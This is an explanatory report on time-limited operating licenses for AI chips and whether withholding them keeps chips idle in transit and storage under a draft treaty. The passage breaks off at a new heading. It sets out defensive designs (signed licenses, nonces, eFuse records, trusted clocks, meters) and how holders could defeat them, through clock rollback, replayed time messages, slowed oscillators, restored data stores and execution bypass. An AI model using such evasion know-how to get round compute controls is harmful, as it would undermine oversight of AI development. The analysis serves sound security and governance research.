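# Time-limited operating licenses for AI chips, and whether withholding them keeps chips idle in transit and storage

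## What an operating license is and why it matters for chips in transit

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is one example. An operating license is a short digital message that such a chip would need to hold in order to compute. Each license would cover a limited time or amount of work, and when it ran out, the chip would stop until a new license arrived. Operating licenses have been described in published designs but are not a feature of chips on sale. They are different from export licenses, which are a government's legal permission to ship goods abroad.

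Many plans for governing AI through its hardware rely on monitoring chips where they run, which doesn't cover chips in transit or storage. A chip might take three weeks to move between monitored data centers, or sit in a warehouse for half a year. Another party, such as the other side of a treaty, would want assurance that the chip did no AI work during that time.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to restrict AI training. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. A country that wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice, wait for approval and let inspectors watch the transfer. Broken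 and surplus chips would count as working chips until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction, so old hardware in storage would still have to be accounted for.

The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to do that many. At the same rate per chip, 1,000 H100s would need about twelve days. A shipment of that size could in principle take an unmonitored two-week detour through an undeclared data center, complete a banned training run, and still arrive with every serial number accounted for. In practice the detour would take longer, because the chips would need racks, power, cooling and fast links between them. Chips in a crate on a truck have none of these, so the concern is crates that someone unpacks along the way and warehouses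 with a large power supply.

Existing methods for tracking chips in transit and storage rely on paperwork and inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chain-of-custody rules under which firms document each transfer and each period of storage along the supply chain. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors trace a random sample of chips through contracts, bills of lading, transport logs and the receiving facility's intake records. It argues that tracing every chip would not be feasible because each one may pass through many distributors and resellers.

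*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) borrows from nuclear inspections. Chips would always be in a production site, a data center, a storage facility, a destruction facility, or in transit with a time limit. Inspectors would name a random sample of chip identifiers, and the operator would have to produce those chips. Facilities might also have to hold chips for a minimum period, so that an operator could not keep claiming that the requested ones had just shipped. Inspectors would also check storage buildings to make sure they were not secretly data centers.

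Most of this is much better evidence of where a chip was than of what it did. Continuous video of a sealed crate would come close to showing that nobody used the contents, and the nuclear-inspired scheme includes video throughout transit, but someone has to film every shipment and the other side has to trust the footage. Even evidence about location can mislead. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia and installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, after which the chips went to China.

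### A chip that is off by default

Operating licenses would let the parties prevent a chip from being used in transit or storage, instead of gathering proof that nobody used it. The issuer (a regulator, a manufacturer or several states together) would sign no licenses for the chip while it was being moved or stored, and would resume once inspectors had confirmed that it was at its declared destination. If the chip disappeared for two weeks along the way, that would still be a breach, but the chip should have done no work during that time.

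A chip that runs normally and shuts down on command can be stopped remotely only if the command reaches it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip in an unknown place, behind physical shielding, with no internet connection. Anyone who had diverted a shipment could easily arrange all three conditions. Petrie instead proposes a deadman's switch, like the handle in a train cab that brakes the train when the driver lets go. The chip computes only if it has recently received authorization, and in his design its allowance (the amount of use it has left) starts at zero each time the power comes on. Blocking messages then doesn't help the holder, since a chip cut off from the issuer ends up off. However, a broken connection or an absent issuer would also stop the chips of honest owners.

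The chip checks the license itself, so the license can reach it by any route and the chip does not need an internet connection. For this reason, the literature usually calls the scheme offline licensing. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, considers data centers that keep their chips off all outside networks for security. The owner would collect the chips' identification numbers, send them to the regulator, in the simplest case by email, and then bring the signed licenses back to the machines.

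A license that can arrive by email from anyone has to be hard to forge, so the issuer signs each one digitally with a private key, which is a secret number. The chip holds the matching public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to produce them. If a thief opened the chip during the weeks it spends in someone else's hands and read out this key, they could not use it to forge a license.

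Checking the signature doesn't stop someone from reusing an old license, because the signature remains genuine. One defense is a nonce, a number used only once. The chip generates a random number, the owner sends it to the issuer, and the issuer signs a license that works only with that number. The chip then rejects a copy of last month's license because it was issued for a different number. The other defense is for the chip to keep a record of the licenses it has already used. That record has to be in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, because shipping a chip means unplugging it, and that would erase a record in ordinary memory.

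In the quickest designs, the license is checked by firmware, the low-level code that starts and manages the chip. Anyone who could load different firmware could leave out the check. The standard protection is secure boot, in which the chip verifies at start-up that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature and does not start if the signature is missing or wrong. Petrie's 2024 paper quotes Nvidia's product documentation to show that the H100 already has secure boot. Several parts of these designs are therefore ordinary, but tying them to a license would be new, and so would trusting the result to withstand determined attackers.

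### Where the proposals came from

The idea grew out of American export controls. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs those controls, tightened its rules on AI chips. It also asked for technical proposals for chips that could themselves limit the training of dangerous models, which the bureau might then exempt from the restrictions.

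Two reports followed in January 2024. One was *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It introduced "operating licenses" as a way to enforce rules, for instance when a chip's owner turned out to have acquired it in breach of an export agreement or refused a legally required check. A security module on the chip would make its functioning depend on a license key that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically.

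The other was *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper from the research organization RAND by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues. Its subtitle is close to a direct reply to the bureau, describing technical solutions to "exempt items" that would otherwise fall under two export control categories (from a copy of RAND's page in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*). The paper divided a licensing system into three parts, later restated by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*: the license, a meter that measures use, and a "throttling action" that limits the chip when no valid license is present.

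In his April 2024 firmware paper, Petrie credited both reports with the mechanism and tried to describe the simplest version that a manufacturer might deliver as a firmware update, possibly to chips it had already sold. The engineering literature has stayed thin since then. Ansari (2026), who catalogs 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance, writes that the ones cited in policy proposals remain largely unexamined from an engineering perspective.

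All this work dealt with smuggling, theft, and halting AI work in an emergency. A stolen chip would soon become useless, and a smuggler would have to keep filing false license applications. Regulators could withhold licenses more broadly if a frontier AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. Keeping chips idle between monitored sites is another use of the same mechanism, and it changes what the mechanism has to achieve.

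Withholding licenses is in one way easier for chips in a declared shipment than for stolen chips, because the issuer knows in advance which chips should be idle and from what date. The issuer has to find out about a theft before it can stop sending licenses.

Licenses must meet a stricter standard to guarantee that chips stay idle in transit than to deter theft. Petrie writes that stolen chips "would not function for long" without new licenses, which is enough against thieves because hardware that stops working within weeks has little resale value. But a treaty partner who wants to know that a chip did nothing between two dates can't be sure if the chip has any allowance left over from before the journey, even one that would run out in a week. O'Gara and colleagues also allow for a chip that only slows down when its license expires. That might discourage a smuggler, but for transit and storage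 the design would have to stop AI work altogether.

### The commercial precedent

Chips that check licenses have been on the market. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of Intel On Demand, which required customers to buy a license to unlock certain functions of a processor they already owned. According to TechSpot, Intel unveiled the technology in 2021 under the name Software Defined Silicon. Owners of Intel's 4th-generation Xeon server processors could pay to activate built-in accelerators.

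Intel seems to have given up its pay-as-you-go chip licensing. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that the project's public code repository was archived in November 2025. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the feature, present on the 4th and 5th generations of Xeon, is missing from Xeon 6. Both articles present this as the end of the program. TechSpot attributes the program's end to customers' dislike of paying again for hardware they had bought. This commercial failure is little evidence of whether the license check worked.

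However, the precedent shows only that a large manufacturer can sell processors that stay partly locked until the customer buys a license. A Xeon without the extra license was still a working processor, whereas an AI chip without an operating license should do no AI work at all. The bigger difference is who would try to break the lock. A company that cracked a paid feature would save a fee and risk a dispute with its supplier. A state that secretly unlocked ten thousand AI chips might gain a military or economic advantage, and it could assign a national laboratory to the task. CNAS's first report makes the general point that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand, as an attacker would in transit and storage.

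### How determined is the adversary?

Whether a design is good enough therefore depends on who holds the chip and what they would risk. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three settings, and O'Gara and colleagues use the same three. In security engineering, an "adversary" is anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including an ordinary company dodging a rule.

| Setting | What the adversary will spend | Attitude to being caught | An example in transit or storage |
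|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Little | Very averse | A cloud company tempted to use chips that should be in storage |
| Covertly adversarial | Substantial resources | Still wants to avoid it | A treaty member that secretly diverts a shipment |
| Openly adversarial | Very significant resources | Indifferent | A state that seizes the chips and leaves the treaty |

The examples in the last column apply the scheme to this problem and do not come from CNAS. Scher and colleagues use the covertly adversarial setting when they ask how soon on-chip controls could support a treaty. That setting is probably the right default for chips in transit too, because a country that keeps declaring its shipments wants others to think it is complying.

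Inspectors have some leverage over chips on a declared journey because they know where the chips are supposed to arrive. CNAS suggests that where occasional physical inspection is possible, it could be enough for chips to be tamper-evident, meaning that an attempt to open or alter them leaves a lasting mark. A covert adversary who broke into a chip on the way would then have to deliver the damaged chip to an inspector or explain why it never arrived. An open adversary does not intend to deliver the chips, so the lock has to resist tampering without the help of inspections for as long as the chips are worth using.

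## How a chip checks a license, step by step

Petrie's 2024 firmware design describes how the license, the meter and the throttling action would fit together on chips that already exist.

### What the license contains

The license is a small file. Petrie's example has four fields, and each one prevents a different kind of misuse.

| Field | Content in the example | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
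| Device ID | The number of one particular chip | Copying one license onto thousands of chips |
| License ID | A serial number that rises with each new license | Using one license on the same chip many times |
| Allowance | 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles | Running forever on a single approval |
| Signature | Made with the issuer's private key | Forging a license or altering the other three fields |

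A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. At 1.7 billion ticks a second, about the speed of an H100, the example license would last a little under a week of continuous use.

Petrie stores the issuer's public key inside the firmware, so secure boot also prevents a holder from substituting their own key. A leak of either the issuer's private key, which signs licenses, or the manufacturer's, which signs firmware, would defeat the license check.

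The device ID is useful only if the holder can't change it. Petrie suggests that a chip with protected memory but no fixed ID generate a random ID and store it in that memory. Owners still need to read the ID, because they have to put it on their license applications.

The chip remembers the highest license ID it has used and accepts only a higher one. An owner who loads license 8 before license 7 can therefore never use license 7. O'Gara and colleagues say the chip rejects any ID lower than the most recent. Taken literally, that rule would let the chip accept the newest license a second time, so the chip must also reject an ID equal to the most recent.

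Later proposals put other things in the license. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) lists a model ID, a budget, a time window and a policy. The proposal is for governing AI agents already in use, whose computing budget would depend on support from the people affected. To check the time window, the chip must know the date, and to check the model ID, it must recognize which AI model it is running. The list omits a device ID, which a scheme for keeping particular chips idle would need.

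### From start-up to halt

In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip goes through these steps:

1. The chip starts, and secure boot checks the firmware.
2. The firmware looks in non-volatile memory for a license and runs four checks on it. The device ID must match the chip. The license ID must be higher than any the chip has used. The allowance must be a sensible amount. The signature must match the issuer's public key.
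3. If no license passes, the chip reports that it has none, requests more, and refuses to compute.
4. If a license passes, the chip records the license ID as used and then adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The chip works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and returns to step 2.

Only the issuer can sign a license, but the issuer can make mistakes, and the check on the allowance protects against those as much as against an attack. Petrie's example of an amount to reject is a negative number, which some software would misread as a very large positive one.

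In step 4, it is important that the chip records the license before adding the allowance. If something interrupts the chip between the two actions, the owner loses a license. In the reverse order, an interruption could leave the chip with an allowance but no record of the license, so the same license would work again. O'Gara and colleagues warn that designers should expect attackers to time power cuts so that the memory update fails.

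Petrie would let the chip store several licenses, so it can move from one to the next without stopping work. Every restart also uses up a license, because in this design the chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off.

The security module that CNAS (2024) outlines would also check that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date.

### Keeping a record that nobody can turn back

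The record of used licenses is the most exposed part of this design because the person it is meant to restrain has possession of it. Ordinary flash memory is easy to write to from outside the chip. If the record were signed, the chip could detect a forged one, but it could not tell that an older copy was out of date, because that copy's signature would also be genuine.

Petrie therefore suggests eFuses, tiny fuses that the chip can burn but nobody can restore. Chips with rollback protection already need this kind of memory to store the minimum firmware version. An attacker who could reset that memory could load old firmware and avoid licensing altogether, so using it for licenses too adds no new weak point.

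A chip can't use fuses to count in ordinary binary, because a burned fuse can't be reset. Going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) would mean setting three bits back to zero. O'Gara and colleagues suggest burning one fuse for each license instead, so that the number of burned fuses is the count. This is simple but uses up fuses quickly.

Petrie guesses that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuses, but he could not establish how many the H100 has. If a chip has 100 and must work for five years (1,825 days), it can use one license about every 18 days. The example license lasts less than a week, so running continuously for five years would take about 270 of them. To fit within 100 fuses, each license would have to allow about 2.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, and a chip that had just loaded one could run for about 18 days after the issuer stopped signing licenses.

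Each restart also uses a fuse, so a chip with 100 fuses can start at most 100 times in its life. An operator who restarted it weekly for maintenance would use up every fuse in less than two years, after which the chip could never accept another license.

This shortage applies to chips already designed. For new chips, Petrie (2025) calculates that about 2,000 antifuses would be enough for daily licenses over five years. (A high voltage creates a permanent connection in an antifuse, rather than breaking one as in a fuse.) Petrie notes that the high voltage comes from outside the circuit that checks the license, so an attacker might disable it. The circuit would therefore need to confirm that it had written the record before granting any allowance.

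### Requesting a license with a nonce

A chip does not need a record of used licenses if each license works only with a new nonce from the chip. When the holder brings a signed license back from the issuer, the chip checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it generated. It then adds the allowance and creates a new nonce for the next renewal.

Petrie proposed this in 2024 as a fallback for chips without suitable memory, and made it his main design in 2025. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) expect renewal requests to be handled either automatically or by people, and the license could arrive on physical media.

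The nonce design depends on good random numbers, because if a nonce repeated, the old license issued for it would work again. With 128-bit nonces, Petrie puts the chance of a new one matching any earlier license at about 10<sup>-25</sup>, assuming 36 trillion earlier licenses. The factors he lists (a million chips, a thousand checking circuits on each, two renewals a day for five years) multiply to 3.65 trillion, so the chance is about ten times smaller.

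However, this holds only if the numbers are random. Someone who tampered with the generator so that it produced only a few different values could reuse old licenses. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness, so that an attacker would have to control all of them, but he concedes that it is hard to verify that a random number generator is sound. For some of the checking circuits, he would build each nonce from a unique ID and a counter stored in antifuses instead of using random numbers, which means the chip needs permanent memory again.

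The issuer also can't tell from a random number alone which chip produced it. An owner with some chips in a monitored data center and others in a crate could therefore submit a number from a crated chip and claim that it came from the data center. The total amount of licensed computing would stay the same, but some of it could happen unmonitored. The 2025 paper treats decisions about whom to authorize as outside its scope. The simplest remedy would be to keep the device ID in the license, so that a crated chip would reject a license issued for another chip.

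The issuer's work also differs between the two designs. Under the stored-ID design, the issuer can send a batch of licenses in advance and then do nothing for months. Owners may save some of them for a time when the issuer has stopped signing, so Petrie suggests that regulators require signed evidence from the chip that it has used its earlier licenses before they issue more. The nonce design makes saving licenses much harder, because the issuer can't sign a license until the chip has produced its nonce. But the issuer has to answer every renewal request, including one after each restart, so a power cut at a data center with 100,000 chips would produce 100,000 requests at once.

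Nonces also have to leave the data center. Petrie estimates that they amount to about 10 kilobytes of data and acknowledges that sending them out may worry operators whose data centers have no outside connection. A random number looks much the same as encrypted data, so a security officer would find it hard to confirm that a file of nonces contained nothing else.

### What it means for a chip to stop

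Petrie's firmware prevents the chip from starting to compute or halts it when the meter reaches zero. O'Gara and colleagues point out that secure boot is already an extreme form of throttling. Al Ramiah and colleagues would accept either an automatic shutdown or a severe slowdown.

In RAND's original scheme, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes it, a chip would slow to 1% of its computational performance when its license expired. This would be gentler on honest owners than a full halt. A slowed chip could presumably still save the state of an interrupted job, run diagnostics and process a new license, whereas a halted chip might hold up a training run spread over thousands of others.

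Letting expired chips keep 1% of their computing power is too much if enough of them are in storage. A warehouse with 1,600 expired H100s would have as much computing power as 16 working ones, the amount above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require chips to be kept in a declared facility. An owner with 100,000 expired H100s, equivalent to 1,000 working ones, could in principle complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the treaty's limit, in about twelve days. The license alone would not prevent this, though few parties could hide the power supply needed to run 100,000 chips.

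A throttle can also limit only one of the chip's abilities, such as memory transfers, which O'Gara and colleagues mention. How much this reduces useful work depends on what the chip is doing, so a figure like 1% means little unless the designer specifies what falls to 1%.

### What to measure and what to block

The meter raises a similar problem. Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed several quantities a license could limit, and O'Gara and colleagues list the kind of work each would track. The gaps listed in the table's right-hand column are inferences from that list.

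| Quantity | Work it tracks | What a meter counting only this could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point operations | High-accuracy matrix multiplication | Models that run on integer arithmetic |
| Integer operations | High-speed matrix multiplication | Training in floating-point arithmetic |
| Data moved to and from memory | Model weights, intermediate results, batches of data | Work that reuses data already on the chip |
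| Data moved between chips | Training and running models across many chips | Any model that fits on one chip |
| Data moved to the host computer | Saving models, loading data | Long computations with little input or output |
| Energy | Overall use of the chip | How much work the energy bought |
| Clock cycles | Overall use of the chip | Whether the chip was busy or idle |

Petrie chose clock cycles because they are the closest stand-in for time, which makes them easy to write rules around, and because all AI chips can count them. A chip probably has several clocks, so it could compare them to detect tampering. His design was meant only to switch chips on or off, not to control what they did. He thinks this makes it simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia introduced in 2021, which had to distinguish mining from other work.

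Counting idle cycles against the allowance is an advantage for chips in transit and storage, because any use would consume allowance and the issuer would not have to predict which kind of arithmetic a cheat might choose. An owner might still object to losing allowance to idle cycles.

Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer to count floating-point operations, which has the advantage that treaties and laws set their limits in the same unit. Chandra and colleagues accept any unit that the hardware can measure. Their examples are operations, running time, tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) and calls to outside tools. Tokens and tool calls would be hard for a chip to recognize, because they are features of the software it runs. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses, data transfers and power. They are meant to help programmers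 find faults, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset counters of this kind, so a license would need a meter that users can't reset.

Whatever the unit, the meter and the throttle must cover all the useful work the chip can do. The chip can do any work the meter misses without spending its allowance, and can continue any work the throttle misses after the allowance runs out. Petrie's 2025 paper calls the second problem "execution bypass" and recommends that auditors examine the chip's physical layout to confirm that every route for computation or data passes through several license checks. In that design, the allowance falls by one with each authorized operation, not with each clock cycle. The same circuit counts and permits the work, so it can't permit a job without counting it.

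Another difficulty is that firmware compares the meter with the allowance only at intervals, so a job that somehow avoided triggering the comparison could keep running after the allowance ran out. Petrie would reduce this risk by tying the comparison to frequent operations that are hard to disable.

### Questions the designs leave open

Nobody has yet shown that all this works together. Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a firmware-only proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, though he said he could not be precise without details that manufacturers keep private. Two years later, Ansari still classes both on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", which he defines as technically plausible but without working prototypes.

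O'Gara and colleagues, whose report grew out of an August 2024 workshop, list several open questions for researchers. They ask whether existing secure boot is good enough for a job it was not designed to do, when the likely attacker is the chip's owner. They also ask how to verify licenses across hundreds of thousands of chips. Each chip checks its own license's signature, which is a small task, so the harder part is probably getting the right license to every chip on time. Other open questions are which quantities to meter, how to meter them securely, and how people might get around the throttling that current chips can do. The report treats the choice of who issues licenses as a matter of policy, but suggests engineers could widen the options by designing licenses that several parties have to sign.

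The remaining question is how much use each license should allow. Petrie's example license permits about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations at the rate per chip that Scher and colleagues assume. Around 1,700 such licenses, spread over as many chips, would be enough for a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in limits on individual chips, since a developer can split a large run into pieces that each stay under the limit. The weakness matters less for a chip in a crate, which should have no allowance. Smaller licenses would leave less unused allowance when someone packs the chip, but owners would have to renew them more often. If the chip records each license with a fuse, frequent renewals would also shorten its working life.

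## What makes a license run out: calendar dates, usage meters and loss of power

How much harm an unused license can do depends on how long it stays usable. "Time-limited" covers three designs: a license can expire on a set date, allow a fixed amount of use (such as a number of clock cycles), or keep its allowance in memory that clears when the chip loses power.

O'Gara and colleagues quote a list of things a license might measure, including "wall-clock time" and "uptime". Wall-clock time passes whether or not the chip has power, while uptime counts only the time the chip is on. The two are nearly the same for a busy chip in a data center, but a chip that spends six months in a warehouse gains six months of wall-clock time and no uptime.

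| What ends the license | What the chip needs | After six months without power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar date | A trusted clock | Expired, if the clock kept running | The holder may be able to falsify the time |
| A number of clock cycles | A meter | Unchanged | Unused licenses never age |
| Loss of power | Memory that clears at power-off | The allowance is gone | The holder can keep the power on |

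### Expiry dates need a trusted clock

An expiry date is the easiest limit to write into a rule, because "this chip may run until 31 March" requires no knowledge of clock speeds. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if a chip had a real-time clock, which keeps the actual date and time, licenses could also lapse unused, so an owner couldn't save them up and use them all at once. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, list accurate timekeeping among the requirements for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a proposal to add a small auditable processor and a protective enclosure to AI hardware.

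A chip has no built-in source for the date. Most digital clocks count the steady vibrations of a quartz crystal. *SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), a survey of clock security, explains that this count begins at an arbitrary moment, when the system powers on. Software gets the date by adding the count to a starting time from an outside source, usually a network, so anyone who controls the starting time or the speed of counting controls the date. A trusted clock is one that the chip's holder can't set back, stop or slow without being detected.

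### Setting the clock back

Users of trial software and rented films have often set a clock back to extend a license. In *how does flex check backdating the computer in trusted storage*, a thread on the support forum of the licensing company Revenera, a customer reports that its testers backdated a computer by two months and turned a trial with 47 days left into one with about 107. The usual defense is to store the latest time the software has read from the clock. According to another thread, *clock windback detection implementation example*, the clock counts as wound back if the stored time is later than the current time plus a tolerance for accidental error.

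An attacker then has a reason to tamper with the stored time. Microsoft's *Best Practices for License Policies*, written for PlayReady, its system for protecting films and other media, describes users who copy the system's entire data store, then later set the clock back and restore the copy. The restored record is genuine but old, so it agrees with the false date and expired rentals play again.

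Microsoft responds by putting a begin date in each license as well as an end date, so a single false date can no longer make both an August rental and a September one valid again. Newer PlayReady devices also send their clock reading with each license request, and the server can refuse a license if the reading is more than an hour off. Under Microsoft's *PlayReady Trusted Clocks*, a device without a trusted clock may not handle expiring licenses at all.

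Begin dates would do little to protect licenses for AI chips. Microsoft acknowledges that users can get around them by keeping more copies of the data store, and relies on this becoming tedious as the number of films grows. A chip's owner has only one thing to unlock, so a single copy saved during a week with a valid license would be enough. The chip therefore needs a record of the latest time reached, stored so that nobody can restore an earlier value.

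The fuses that Petrie proposed for counting licenses would work only for slow counts. Burning one fuse a day would use 365 a year, and burning one an hour would use 8,760. For faster counts, O'Gara and colleagues suggest protected flash memory, which can store large numbers but wears out if the chip writes to it constantly, so they propose saving the value at intervals, perhaps once an hour.

If the time were saved only once an hour, a chip that always lost power after 59 minutes would never save a later time. A capacitor could hold enough charge to save the current time as the power failed. O'Gara and colleagues also describe rounding a counter up each time the chip starts. If the chip rounded up by an hour, frequent restarts would make its recorded time run fast instead of standing still.

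### Stopping the clock

Even if a chip's stored date can only move forward, the chip can't detect time that passes while it has no power. Suppose a chip loses power on 1 March with a license valid until 31 March, and is powered on again on 1 October. Its counter restarts from zero, and the latest date in its memory is 1 March. Nothing inside the chip changed during those seven months, so it can't measure how long it was off. If the holder sets the chip's date to 1 March, that matches the stored date, and the license appears to have 30 days left.

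The same problem arises in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that shield a program even from the machine's own operating system. The operating system can still pause the program. *Triad* (2023), which describes a way to give such programs reliable time, points out that a program cannot determine how long a pause lasted when it resumes. Triad therefore marks the stored time as "tainted" after any interruption. A chip that has lost power should likewise treat the date as unknown.

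The alternative is to keep the clock running. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a battery inside the chip's enclosure that would last through "reboots, shipping, and shelf time". They also raise the possibility of powering chips during shipment, as is done with refrigerated freight. A clock alone needs very little energy, and a coin-sized battery can run the one in an ordinary PC for years.

The harder problem is that the holder might remove the battery. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo that preceded Petrie and Aarne's report, proposes protecting the real-time clock with the same sensors that detect tampering with the chip. The battery would need that protection too. O'Gara and colleagues would add capacitors that store enough energy to trigger a response even if the battery drained faster than expected.

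Batteries also fail on their own, so the designer has to decide what the chip does when its clock is no longer valid. Microsoft's *Time Restrictions*, which covers its older Windows Media licenses, describes an optional grace period. A device whose clock had become unset would estimate the time from the last secure reading and could keep playing for a set number of hours. The default was zero hours, which would also be the right setting for an AI chip, because relying on the last secure reading would have the same effect as using a clock that had stopped. However, an honest owner with a dead battery would then have to obtain a trustworthy time before doing any work.

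### Slowing the clock

A holder could slow the clock instead of stopping it. A quartz crystal's frequency depends on its temperature. Nasrullah and Anwar cite research in which a laser aimed at a crystal changed its frequency. O'Gara and colleagues warn that interference with the power supply might also change the clock's rate.

Ordinary clock drift is too small to matter much for licenses that last days or weeks. Nasrullah and Anwar say that inexpensive crystals can drift by several minutes a day. At five minutes a day, a clock would be 15 hours off after six months. Tampering can cause much larger errors. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that an attacker can misconfigure Trusted Platform Modules, the security chips in many computers, so that their clocks run up to 32.5% fast or slow. A 30-day license on a clock running 32.5% slow would last about 44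 days.

O'Gara and colleagues propose a clock that constantly corrects for temperature and pressure. Its sensors would trigger a protective response, such as deleting the chip's private keys, if their readings looked wrong. That would address heat and cold, but processors also change speed on purpose to save energy. Nasrullah and Anwar describe how software with high-level access can change a processor's frequency without passing the change on to the clock, which then converts cycles into seconds at the wrong rate.

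Recent Intel processors have a time counter that runs at a fixed rate, whatever the speed of the computing cores. TriHaRd, a timekeeping protocol for trusted execution environments, checks this counter by measuring how many simple additions a core completes while the counter advances by a set amount. If that number changes, either the counter or the core has sped up or slowed down. The check works only while the core's speed stays fixed, so TriHaRd measures the number again whenever that speed changes. It also can't detect when the counter and the core slow down by the same proportion, so TriHaRd regularly checks an outside source of time.

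For a license, those outside checks could be fairly rare. If a chip had to confirm the time at each monthly renewal, a clock running 32.5% slow would give the holder about two extra weeks before the discrepancy became obvious.

### Supplying a false time from outside

A chip that gets the date from outside depends on a connection that its holder controls. GPS signals carry the time, but Nasrullah and Anwar note that someone with physical access to a receiver can replace the antenna with a cheap device that generates false signals. O'Gara and colleagues discuss locating chips with satellite services that authenticate their signals, but they add that a secure clock near the chip may be necessary to detect old signals that someone has recorded and replayed. Authenticated signals are therefore not much help to a chip that has lost track of time and needs them to set its clock.

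Signed messages from an internet time server have a similar problem. The signature shows who issued the time, but the holder can deliver the message months later. Nasrullah and Anwar describe an attack in which researchers kept the victim's clock stuck at one moment by replaying recorded time messages.

The remedy, as with licenses, is a nonce, a random number from the chip that the server signs together with the current time. The chip then rejects old messages, though the holder can still delay the new one. If the chip timed the wait with its own counter and rejected any answer that took more than an hour, its date could be at most about an hour behind, provided the counter was accurate. A chip that lost power while waiting would have to discard the nonce and start again.

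None of this helps if the time server sends false times. Nasrullah and Anwar cite a study in which a few malicious servers, added to the pool that supplies time to much of the internet, could disrupt clocks across whole countries. A chip could require signed times from several independent servers and accept the date only if those times agreed.

TriHaRd also checks the time against neighboring machines, and it tolerates an attacker who controls just under half of them. Assuming such a limit is sensible in a cloud data center with many customers, but the assumption fails when the adversary owns every machine in the building. A licensed chip would therefore have to confirm the time with parties that its holder doesn't control.

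An attacker could also sabotage a chip by setting its clock too far ahead. In the original Triad protocol, machines adopted the fastest clock among their neighbors. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) found that one compromised machine could push the clocks of honest machines arbitrarily far into the future. On a licensed chip, this would make every current license expire at once. The rule against moving backward would make the damage worse, because a chip that had once accepted the year 2040 would reject the correct date for more than a decade. In TriHaRd, neighbors can confirm a machine's clock but not change it, and the protocol raises an alarm if the time counter jumps too far during an interruption. A licensed chip would need a similar limit, along with a secure way to correct mistakes.

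If a chip has to exchange a nonce with a trusted party to learn the date, it might as well use the exchange to request a license. Petrie's 2025 design does this, so it doesn't need a clock. The nonce proves that a license is new but can't be used to measure how much time has passed since the chip generated the nonce, so the design uses a meter to make the license run out.

### Counting cycles instead of days

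At an H100's speed, the example license of 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles in Petrie's 2024 paper would last

10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or about 6.8 days.

This amounts to 6.8 days of running time. A license stored with a switched-off chip would lose none of that time, even after six months in a warehouse. Ten unused licenses would allow 68 days of computing whenever the owner chose to use them. The chip doesn't need to know the date, though, so the attacks on clocks described above don't help the holder.

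In Petrie and Aarne's proposal, a chip would stop if it had operated for too long without a new license, as measured by either a secure clock or a cycle counter. They warn in a footnote of the cycle counter's main drawback, which is that an operator might secretly leave the chip unused to save up running time. Suppose an operator received one of Petrie's licenses each week but used only half of them. After a year it would have 26 left over, enough for almost six months of continuous running. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports, which would at least let the issuer see how much running time each operator had saved.

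Slowing down the whole chip doesn't let the holder do more work under a license measured in cycles. At half speed, the example license would last 13.6 days instead of 6.8, but the chip would do half as much work each second. The license limits the total amount of work, and the holder can choose how quickly to do it.

If the meter and the computing circuits run on different clocks, a holder who could slow only the meter's clock would get extra computing from a license. Slowing it to a tenth of its normal speed would allow 68 days of full-speed computing. The simplest defense is for the meter to count the same clock signal that drives the computing circuits, so that slowing one also slows the other. A separate memory clock could also let a holder get more from a license. If memory kept its normal speed while the computing circuits slowed down, the circuits would spend fewer cycles waiting for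 data, and each cycle might do slightly more work.

### Checking one meter against another

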